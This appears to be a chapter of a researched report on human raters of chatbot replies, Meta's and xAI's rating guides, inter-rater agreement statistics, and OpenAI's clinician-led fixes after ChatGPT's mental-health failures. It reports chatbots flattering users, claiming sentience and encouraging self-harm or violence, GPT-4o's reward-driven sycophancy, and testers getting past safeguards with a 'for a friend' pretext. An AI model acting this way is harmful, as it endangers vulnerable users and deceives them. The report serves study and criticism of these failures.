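Generalist raters at GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour. Super raters get $20 or more for the same kind of work, usually because they have a master's or doctoral degree. Raters hired through staffing agencies earn about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. These rates are slightly better than those for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, whose raters at Appen and Accenture earned as little as $14, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

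Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt that fell far outside their knowledge. Google then ended this, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, and raters had to grade the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the grades are used to approve or reject a model, not to train it, and one bad grade does little damage. Levario's rewriting and instruction-drafting sound more like training, though both descriptions could be true of different tasks. In either case, a rater who can't check a drug dose can still see that a reply is fluent and well laid out, so a confident mistake may get a good grade.

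Raters elsewhere complain of similar problems. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and the union ran the survey with an advocacy group.

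Asked about working conditions, Google says the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi is responsible for them. Eidelson reports that Google also says it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

### xAI's tutors and the market for experts

xAI took a different approach with Grok by employing many of its raters directly, as "AI tutors". They formed its largest team, with about 1,500 people, until the company laid off at least 500 of them on 12 September 2025. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* describes how it sorted them. On Thursday night xAI asked the team to take a series of tests by the next morning, and on Friday night it told people by email that it no longer needed most generalists. According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500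 Staff*, the tests covered coding, finance and medicine, but also "personality and model behaviour" and attempts to make Grok misbehave. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post in which it promised to increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* recounts. The company advertised $45 to $100 an hour for tutors, about three to six times the starting pay of a generalist at GlobalLogic.

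The tenfold increase doesn't seem to have lasted, if it ever happened. In March 2026 xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026), but it also laid off more tutors that month. By June it had paused hiring specialists. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* describes the pause as temporary and attributes it partly to an overloaded human resources department. xAI did not respond to questions. A few days later, an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, took over the team, which still had hundreds of tutors, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

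Specialists of this kind can make Grok better at finance, but a credit analyst has no special skill in judging whether a reply about immigration is insulting. xAI listed safety among the fields it was hiring for in September 2025, but it hasn't disclosed how many people it hired in that field. It's therefore hard to tell whether the change of staff helped or hurt its ability to fix failures like those in July.

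OpenAI gets many of its raters from recruitment firms. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, including for sycophancy. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays this report and a later one, which found that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Pay on some assignments exceeds $50 an hour. This reporting is unusually direct evidence that a large developer has people grade replies for the same fault that caused an incident, but it rests on leaked documents and a few anonymous workers.

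The same contractors described colleagues who have a chatbot do the grading for them. Mercor, a firm that supplies some of the contractors, answered that its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. This is hard to detect. Auditors are instructed to avoid AI detectors as unreliable and to look instead for signs such as repetitive phrasing and very fast replies.

Another contractor, who has worked for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worse reply, and doubted that it made much difference. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose that 82% of honest raters prefer a candid reply to a flattering one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.5. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, the preference in the data falls to 79% and the gap to 1.3. If that tenth instead choose the reply they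 think is worse, the preference falls to 76% and the gap to 1.1. So a few such raters weaken the correction without reversing it. The gap shrinks by a larger proportion when nearly all honest raters agree. If 95% of them prefer the candid reply and a tenth of all raters choose at random, the preference falls to 90.5% and the gap from 2.9 to 2.3.

High pay and credentials don't remove the time pressure either. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, given the pseudonym Victoria, who rated for a leading AI laboratory through one of these firms. Soon after she started, the laboratory drastically cut the time for each task, and contractors were not paid for tasks that ran over. OpenAI and Spring Health have both recruited clinicians, the most specialised raters, for mental-health conversations.

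Meta also relied on outsourcing, partly to a firm in Nairobi called Sama. Arends (2026) reports in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that in April 2026 Sama announced it was making more than 1,000 workers redundant after Meta ended its engagement there. She also cites the research group SOMO, which counted at least 30 intermediaries that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use for data work. A developer with a workforce this scattered has to put its standards in writing, and journalists have obtained two such sets of rules.

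### Meta's standards and xAI's instructions

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, wrote that the rules defined what "Meta staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviors" when building and training these products.

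One of Meta's rules was "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*. Examples of acceptable replies included one calling a child's body "a work of art" and one arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Under Meta's standards, an acceptable reply was not necessarily an ideal or even a preferable one.

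That caveat matters less than it may seem, because a rater who followed the standards would have had to pass the reply to the child, whatever she thought of it. If the developer then trained the chatbot only against unacceptable replies, the training would not have discouraged this one. A middle rating between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" might have let raters record their unease. But the people who wrote the standards had considered flirting with children and decided to permit it, so a middle rating would probably not have been enough.

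The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta called their inclusion an error, but its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that the passage's inclusion was "inexplicable." Deleting it changes how raters grade replies from then on, but does not alter a model that has already learned from grades given under the old rule. Meta has not disclosed whether there were any such grades.

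xAI's instructions to its tutors caused less of a scandal, but they show more clearly how a guide can tilt a chatbot's politics. Business Insider obtained training documents in February 2025, and CBS News summarises its findings. xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it was also to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, xAI also had reviewers challenge replies on feminism and socialism.

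Any sensible guide would include the rule against false balance, but a tutor applying it has to decide which debates have only one reasonable side, and two tutors with different politics will decide differently. Tutors will then decide many of these cases in one direction, because the list of things to look out for has them looking for one kind of bias, and they will find more of it than of any other. xAI doesn't appear to have answered the report publicly. Musk has said that he wants "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", which may be the reasoning behind the instructions. No public evidence connects the tutors' grades to the posts of July 2025, which xAI blamed on its system prompt.

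### Why 75% agreement can be poor

A developer can check whether raters understand a guide the same way by giving several of them the same replies. The simplest measure is the share of replies they agree on, but it is misleading because raters would agree on many replies by chance, especially when most replies deserve the same grade.

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 replies, and each calls 60 of them, or 30%, unacceptable.

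| | Second rater: unacceptable | Second rater: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: unacceptable | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| First rater: acceptable | 25 | 115 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 150 replies, or 75%. If each had marked a random 30% as unacceptable without reading, they would both say "unacceptable" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, for a total agreement of 58%.

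Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the agreement the developer observes and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.40$$

By chance alone, the raters would agree on 58% of replies, and they agreed on 75%. Kappa divides that 17-point gain by the 42 points between chance and full agreement, which gives about 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. The table shows that of the 60 replies the first rater calls unacceptable, which are the ones a repair is meant to address, the second rater agrees on only 35.

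The rarer the fault, the more flattering raw agreement becomes:

| Replies each rater calls unacceptable | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 75% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 2% | 97% | 96.1% | 0.23 |

In the last row, the raters agree 97% of the time, but when one flags a reply, the other flags it only a quarter of the time. A high accuracy score can also hide missed violations. GlobalLogic expects content moderators to be 97% accurate, but if 2% of the items broke the rules, a moderator who approved everything would score 98%. Fraizer reports that the company also restricts how many questions moderators may ask each other.

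Kappa's value depends on how common the fault is, as the table shows, so kappas from a random sample of traffic may not be comparable with those from a set full of hard cases. The basic version also counts two raters who choose neighbouring steps on a four-step scale as disagreeing just as much as two who choose opposite ends. Weighted kappa fixes this by penalising larger gaps more. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle many raters who have each seen only some of the replies.

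Correcting for chance lowers the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters to about 0.46, if either reply was equally likely to win and chance alone would give 50%. OpenAI's mental-health clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, which can't be corrected without knowing how often they used each grade. The figure of 0.77 for Spring Health's clinicians already allows for chance. That figure and the Sparrow results suggest that clear rules and practice can reduce disagreement a good deal, though the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

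High agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. Meta's standards allowed sensual talk with children, so two contractors who followed them perfectly would have approved it with a kappa of 1. Two raters who secretly paste their tasks into the same chatbot will also agree very often, and an auditor who looks only at kappa might mistake them for the project's best raters.

### When disagreement follows background

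Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless or because the guide is vague. But they can also read a reply carefully, understand the rules and still disagree about whether it is harmful. To study this kind of disagreement, a developer needs many more raters per reply than the usual one to three.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a project led by researchers at Google, collects ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters judged whether each conversation contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation or other faults. In one part of the dataset, more than 100 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The other part has 990 conversations, each judged by around 70 raters from the United States and India. The dataset records each rater's gender, age and ethnicity, and it keeps every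 individual answer.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues analysed all 1,340 conversations and found that a rater's background helped predict whether they would call a conversation unsafe, but a single trait seldom did so alone. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. More severe harm affected judgements in every ethnic group, most strongly among South Asian and Indigenous raters. A developer that balanced its raters by gender and ethnicity separately could therefore miss some of these differences. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so raters would probably disagree less about ordinary ones.

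*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how such differences between raters affect the trained model. It uses 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on the preferences of different groups behaved differently. So the choice of raters can affect a repair even if the guide stays the same.

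Spring Health's clinicians and the physicians in the clinical-reasoning study also sometimes disagreed, but neither study was designed to test whether the experts' backgrounds explained this.

### Turning many grades into one

A developer with several grades for the same reply usually trains on the majority vote, which works well against random mistakes. If each of three raters independently gets a clear case right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

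Majority voting works badly when raters disagree because their views differ. If 30% of the population would find a reply unacceptable because it insults a group they belong to, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will reject it about 22% of the time, and a majority of nine about 10% of the time. Adding raters gives the developer a more reliable measure of the majority's view, but also makes it more likely that the people the reply insults will be overruled.

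Majority vote also discards information about how divided the raters were. If 82 of 100 raters prefer a candid reply and the developer trains the reward model on all 100 choices, the loss is lowest when the candid reply's reward is 1.5 higher than the other reply's. If the developer trains only on the majority verdict, the loss keeps falling as that gap grows, just as it would if all 100 raters had agreed.

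Experts are most useful when there is a fact to get right. A clinician is more likely than a generalist to recognise that a user is describing the start of a manic episode, and letting four generalists outvote her would make the grade worse. But experts cost more and are harder to find, and their training gives them no special authority on whether a joke is offensive or a reply politically slanted. They must also follow the same guide as other raters. If it had a rule as bad as Meta's, they might object, but the developer would have to give them a way to do so.

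The remaining option is to keep all the grades and train on the share of raters who objected. Ali and colleagues found that this kind of training reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than majority vote did. It's one study, and a less toxic model isn't necessarily better in other respects, but the result fits the argument about discarded information. A developer that keeps all the grades can also set its own threshold, such as treating a reply as unacceptable once 20% of raters object.

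Somebody still has to choose that threshold, and estimating the share takes many raters. An estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 26 percentage points with three raters and about 5 with 70. Few companies will pay for 70 raters on every reply. More realistically, a company could have a large, varied group rate a sample of replies, find the topics on which the raters disagree, and assign extra raters to those topics. For replies about suicide or psychosis, the money is probably better spent on a few clinicians and a longer guide.

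## What did expert grading achieve after ChatGPT's mental-health failures?

After clinicians helped OpenAI revise ChatGPT in autumn 2025, the company estimated that the share of replies in live use that failed to meet its rating guides had dropped by 65% to 80%. The model probably improved, since clinicians, automated graders and live monitoring all found better replies. The size of the improvement is far less certain, and OpenAI changed so many other things at once that its figures don't isolate the effect of the clinicians' grades.

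### The deaths and lawsuits of 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped with his plans, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the legal organisations representing the family. In the complaint they call ChatGPT a "suicide coach" and accuse OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Part of their case concerns a missing filter rather than the model's training. They argue that OpenAI could already block such conversations, because it blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

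OpenAI answered that Raine had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he had got around its safety features. The news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the family's lawyer, who said OpenAI had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". According to LexisNexis, OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and gave the transcripts to the court under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's account against the full conversations.

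Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, over three further suicides and four episodes that the plaintiffs describe as psychosis brought on by AI. In February 2026 a court combined several such cases into a single California proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more, and asks the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

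In another case, a mother wrote in the *New York Times* that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it did not alert anyone, as a human therapist would have had to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A rater might have found little to mark down in those replies, because part of what was missing, alerting someone, would have happened outside the conversation.

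### What such failures look like

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, were psychologically harmed by using a chatbot. Of the 391,562 messages in the logs, about 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, the model that had received the flattering update of April 2025, and about 12% from conversations with GPT-5. Many of the users belonged to a support group and some had appeared in the press, so the logs show what severe cases look like but not how common they are.

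The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a model label every message. On a sample, the model agreed with the researchers' majority label nearly as well as the researchers agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.61, corrected for chance). It did worse on violent thoughts, one of the rarest and most serious categories. Two researchers reread all 133 messages it had given that label and confirmed only 82. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81.

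The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages. In over a third, they said the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, in one case calling an idea "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings about 66% of the time, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only about 56% of the time. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of cases. They discouraged violence after only 17% of violent messages. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would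 kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. This correlation may arise because people who are already attached to a chatbot are more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking. Still, it suggests that problems are concentrated in long conversations, which raters are least likely to review.

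OpenAI had noticed a similar pattern. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the Raine lawsuit, the company admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company also admitted that its filters sometimes let harmful replies through because they underestimated how serious the content was.

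As in Bing's long sessions, the model continues the text of the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages of shared fantasy it is likely to produce more of the same. The training does not wear away, because the model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. But if raters have mostly graded short exchanges, their grades contain little information about what the model should do so late in a conversation. This explanation is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's account.

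### What the clinicians did

OpenAI describes its work on ChatGPT as a five-step process. It maps the kinds of harm, measures them, has outside experts review its definitions, changes the model and the product, then measures again. It applied this process to three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, meaning an attachment that displaces the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

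The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them did at least one of four tasks:

- writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health
- analysing the model's replies from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of replies from different models
- giving general advice on the approach

Of the experts' work, only the ideal replies they wrote are clearly suited to training, most likely by supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI certainly used the ratings to compare models, but its account doesn't make clear whether it also used them to train a reward model. "Expert grading" is therefore a loose name for the experts' work, and some of the improvement may have come from their writing good replies rather than marking bad ones.

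OpenAI published examples of the behaviour it was aiming for. In one, a user says he prefers talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". In another, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear but tells him plainly that no outside force can do this, then gives him calming exercises and suggests people to contact. A rater has to judge both the kindness and the correction in such a reply, because a kind reply that accepted the belief would fail, and a blunt correction presumably would too.

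### The results of October 2025

OpenAI released the revised model on 3 October 2025 and published these results on 27 October:

| Measurement | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Replies that passed the automated graders, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
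| The same change expressed as a fall in failing replies | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failing replies in live traffic since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The third row is simple arithmetic on the second, and the rest are OpenAI's figures. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies in total.

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people. Nobody can calculate from the published figures how many of those people still receive a bad reply, because OpenAI reported how much the rate of bad replies fell in live traffic but not the starting rate.

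### Why the figures can't be merged

The rows can't be combined into one meaningful estimate, because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the other rows compare it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had claimed that the August model gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October model then cut the remainder by 65%, it should give about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, since 0.75 × 0.35 is about 0.26. The clinicians found 39% fewer. The two results need not contradict each other, because live traffic includes many conversations that are easier than the ones the clinicians saw.

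The clinicians' figures also have wide margins of error, which OpenAI did not publish. If each model wrote half of the 677 replies about psychosis and mania, and clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's, an observed 39% fall in the rate of objections would be compatible with a true fall of between about 23% and 51%. The figures are therefore too imprecise to conclude that the repair worked better for suicide (52%) than for psychosis (39%).

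Disagreement between the clinicians may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. If each of them misjudged 15% of replies at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time, which is within the 71% to 77% that OpenAI reports. A true fall in undesired replies from 40% to 15%, a 63% reduction, would then appear as a fall from 43% to about 26%, a 41% reduction. But if the clinicians disagreed because they had different views of good care, there is no single true rate.

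The automated scores have the opposite problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document on these tests, explains that the company built them around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. A model will score badly on a collection of its own failures. If two equally good models each failed on a different tenth of prompts, the second would look almost perfect on a test made only of the first one's failures. This selection could explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%, although it's hard to believe that it explains all of it.

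The scores also depend on how OpenAI runs the tests. In the addendum, the self-harm results rose from 87% to 93% for users who express intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions, while the blog post gives a rise from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide together. When OpenAI retested the August model for a later release, its emotional reliance score was 69%, up from 51% in October. Since the model was the same, the 18-point difference presumably reflects a change in the test or the grader.

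OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good reply. Outside experts reviewed them, but a model could follow these definitions closely and still do something that other clinicians would object to. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the company's documents contain "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests measure beyond the category names.

Another complication is that OpenAI changed the product while it was revising the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions and began sending some sensitive messages to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that this rerouting happens message by message (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user could therefore get a safer reply in October because a different model wrote it. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm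 to the "additional safeguards and the improved model" together.

If the router sent people to GPT-5 Thinking after the October update, some of them may have received worse replies than the default model would have given. In OpenAI's own later tests, GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, passed 47% of the mental-health cases, while the October version of the default model passed 94%.

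OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of grading. It would have to train two versions from the same starting point, one with the clinicians' grades and one without, and test both with the same hotlines and routing. Its tests for side effects found little damage elsewhere. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

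### Later models and risk that builds up slowly

Some of the improvement disappeared with the next release. GPT-5.1 Instant arrived on 12 November 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares it with the October model:

| Share of replies that passed | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
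| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

From the October model to GPT-5.1 Instant, the share of failing replies doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance. OpenAI calls these slight regressions, and the new model was still far better than the one from August. Early trials with users found a slight improvement on mental health and a possible decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI had set out to make GPT-5.1 Instant more conversational, which may have worked against the October repair, though the company doesn't give this as the cause.

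The test conversations were typically very long, and their earlier replies contained bad behaviour from past models. Such a test measures whether a model can recover from another model's mistakes, but not whether it would have made them itself. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched to simulated users whose messages depend on what the chatbot has just said. It also began grading every reply instead of only the last. On these tests, GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant.

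In the same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further training on risk that becomes visible only over time. In single long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about worrying messages, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

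OpenAI again left out the starting rates. But if the rate of safe replies in long conversations about suicide rose by half, it was at most 67% before, because it can't be above 100% now. In October 2025 the company had put its latest models' reliability in challenging long conversations at over 95%. The later tests used different and evidently harder conversations, so the model had not necessarily become worse. Still, a developer can score very well on one set of long conversations and have a serious problem on another.

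The safety summaries can be wrong too. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI limits how long it keeps them and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which reduces the harm a mistaken summary can do.

This work shows that grading replies one at a time can miss warning signs in earlier messages. A request for help with a farewell letter to colleagues is ordinary, unless the user wrote the day before that she wanted to die. A rater who sees only the request and the reply would approve a cheerful draft, and training on that grade would make the model more likely to write such drafts. Proper grading requires the rater to read the earlier messages, perhaps from several conversations, which takes far longer.

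OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that comply with its policies, which doesn't show how many conversations contain a failure. If 99% of replies are safe and failures occur independently, a conversation with 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failure. In practice failures probably cluster, so more than 37% of such conversations would have none, while a few would have many. Spring Health's scale for suicide risk avoids this problem because it rates each conversation by its worst reply.

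Even a rating for the whole conversation is an incomplete training signal. If a chatbot accepts a delusion in its tenth reply and encourages a dangerous act in its eightieth, a low grade on the last reply does little to discourage the earlier mistake. The developer would do better to have a clinician mark where the conversation first went wrong.

### Tests by outsiders

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants stricter regulation of chatbots, has published the most critical results. In its first study of ChatGPT in 2025, it judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. Its researchers also posed as three 13-year-olds. Kaun (2026), in a presentation for CCDH, reported that they could easily get past ChatGPT's safeguards by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

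For its next study, CCDH sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Quinn reported in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies and 63 of GPT-5's to be harmful. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

The difference of 9 percentage points in harmful replies could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. The difference in follow-ups is far too large to be due to chance, but people could disagree about what it means. OpenAI's own example of a good reply to the man who feared aircraft ends by asking which part frightens him most. A clinician might approve of keeping a frightened person talking, while CCDH sees such invitations as a way to hold users'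 attention. An offer to extend a dangerous diet plan is harder to defend.

CCDH and OpenAI also disagree about what makes a reply safe. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers within safety limits where earlier models might have refused. CCDH found that GPT-5 often put a warning next to harmful advice, and CCDH still counted those replies as harmful. At about this time, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most of its restrictions on ChatGPT.

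CCDH probably tested the version of GPT-5 from before the October update. If so, its study provides little evidence about the repair, but it casts doubt on OpenAI's earlier claim that the August model was already safer than GPT-4o.

Tests of later models give mixed results. *Beyond Simulations* repeated an existing test of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk, and counted how often each model answered directly:

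| Model | All 30 questions | High-risk questions (5) | Very high-risk questions (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2% | 56.2% | 0.2% |

Ash, an app designed for mental-health support, answered directly only 11% of the time, and never on the high-risk questions. A direct answer isn't always bad, since someone who asks for a suicide statistic may need it for an essay. The high-risk results are more worrying, but they depend on just five questions, and one question accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers in the last column. At least, the models released after October 2025 did not become steadily more cautious.

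For psychosis, the outside evidence is somewhat more favourable to OpenAI. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* examined patients' records and found many of its cases after GPT-4o's release, though its design can't show that the model caused them. It also cites recent simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly poorly in long conversations and GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. This fits OpenAI's claim of progress since GPT-4o, but the two models are several releases apart, so the simulations can't show that the clinicians' work in particular caused the improvement.

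Chatbots still have difficulty with subtle signs of mental illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment in which Yeung and colleagues simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the users only implied. In *Sensing but not alerting*, Nouyed, Kozlowski and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT on simulated conversations about skin complaints that can reflect an underlying psychotic disorder, such as a false belief that parasites have infested the skin. As the title suggests, ChatGPT could pick up signs of a mental-health problem without directing the user to suitable care. A rating guide can require that referral, but only if its writers anticipate patients who believe their problem is a skin condition.

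## Can users' own ratings do the correcting?

Hired raters and clinicians see a tiny fraction of what a chatbot writes, while its users see all of it. A developer that puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply gets free ratings on the questions people really ask. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that users of BlenderBot 3, a research demo chatbot from Meta, gave 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in about 15 weeks, while hired raters labelled 22,928 messages from the same conversations.

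Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a weak correction because they record whether the user liked the reply. Hired raters can follow a guide that requires them to mark down flattery, but users rate without a guide, and they are the ones being flattered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had adjusted GPT-4o's personality several times since its launch in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released another update, which combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

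The update had done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets and in its trial with users. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers who felt something was off didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

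OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident.

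In that statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that each change had looked beneficial alone, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

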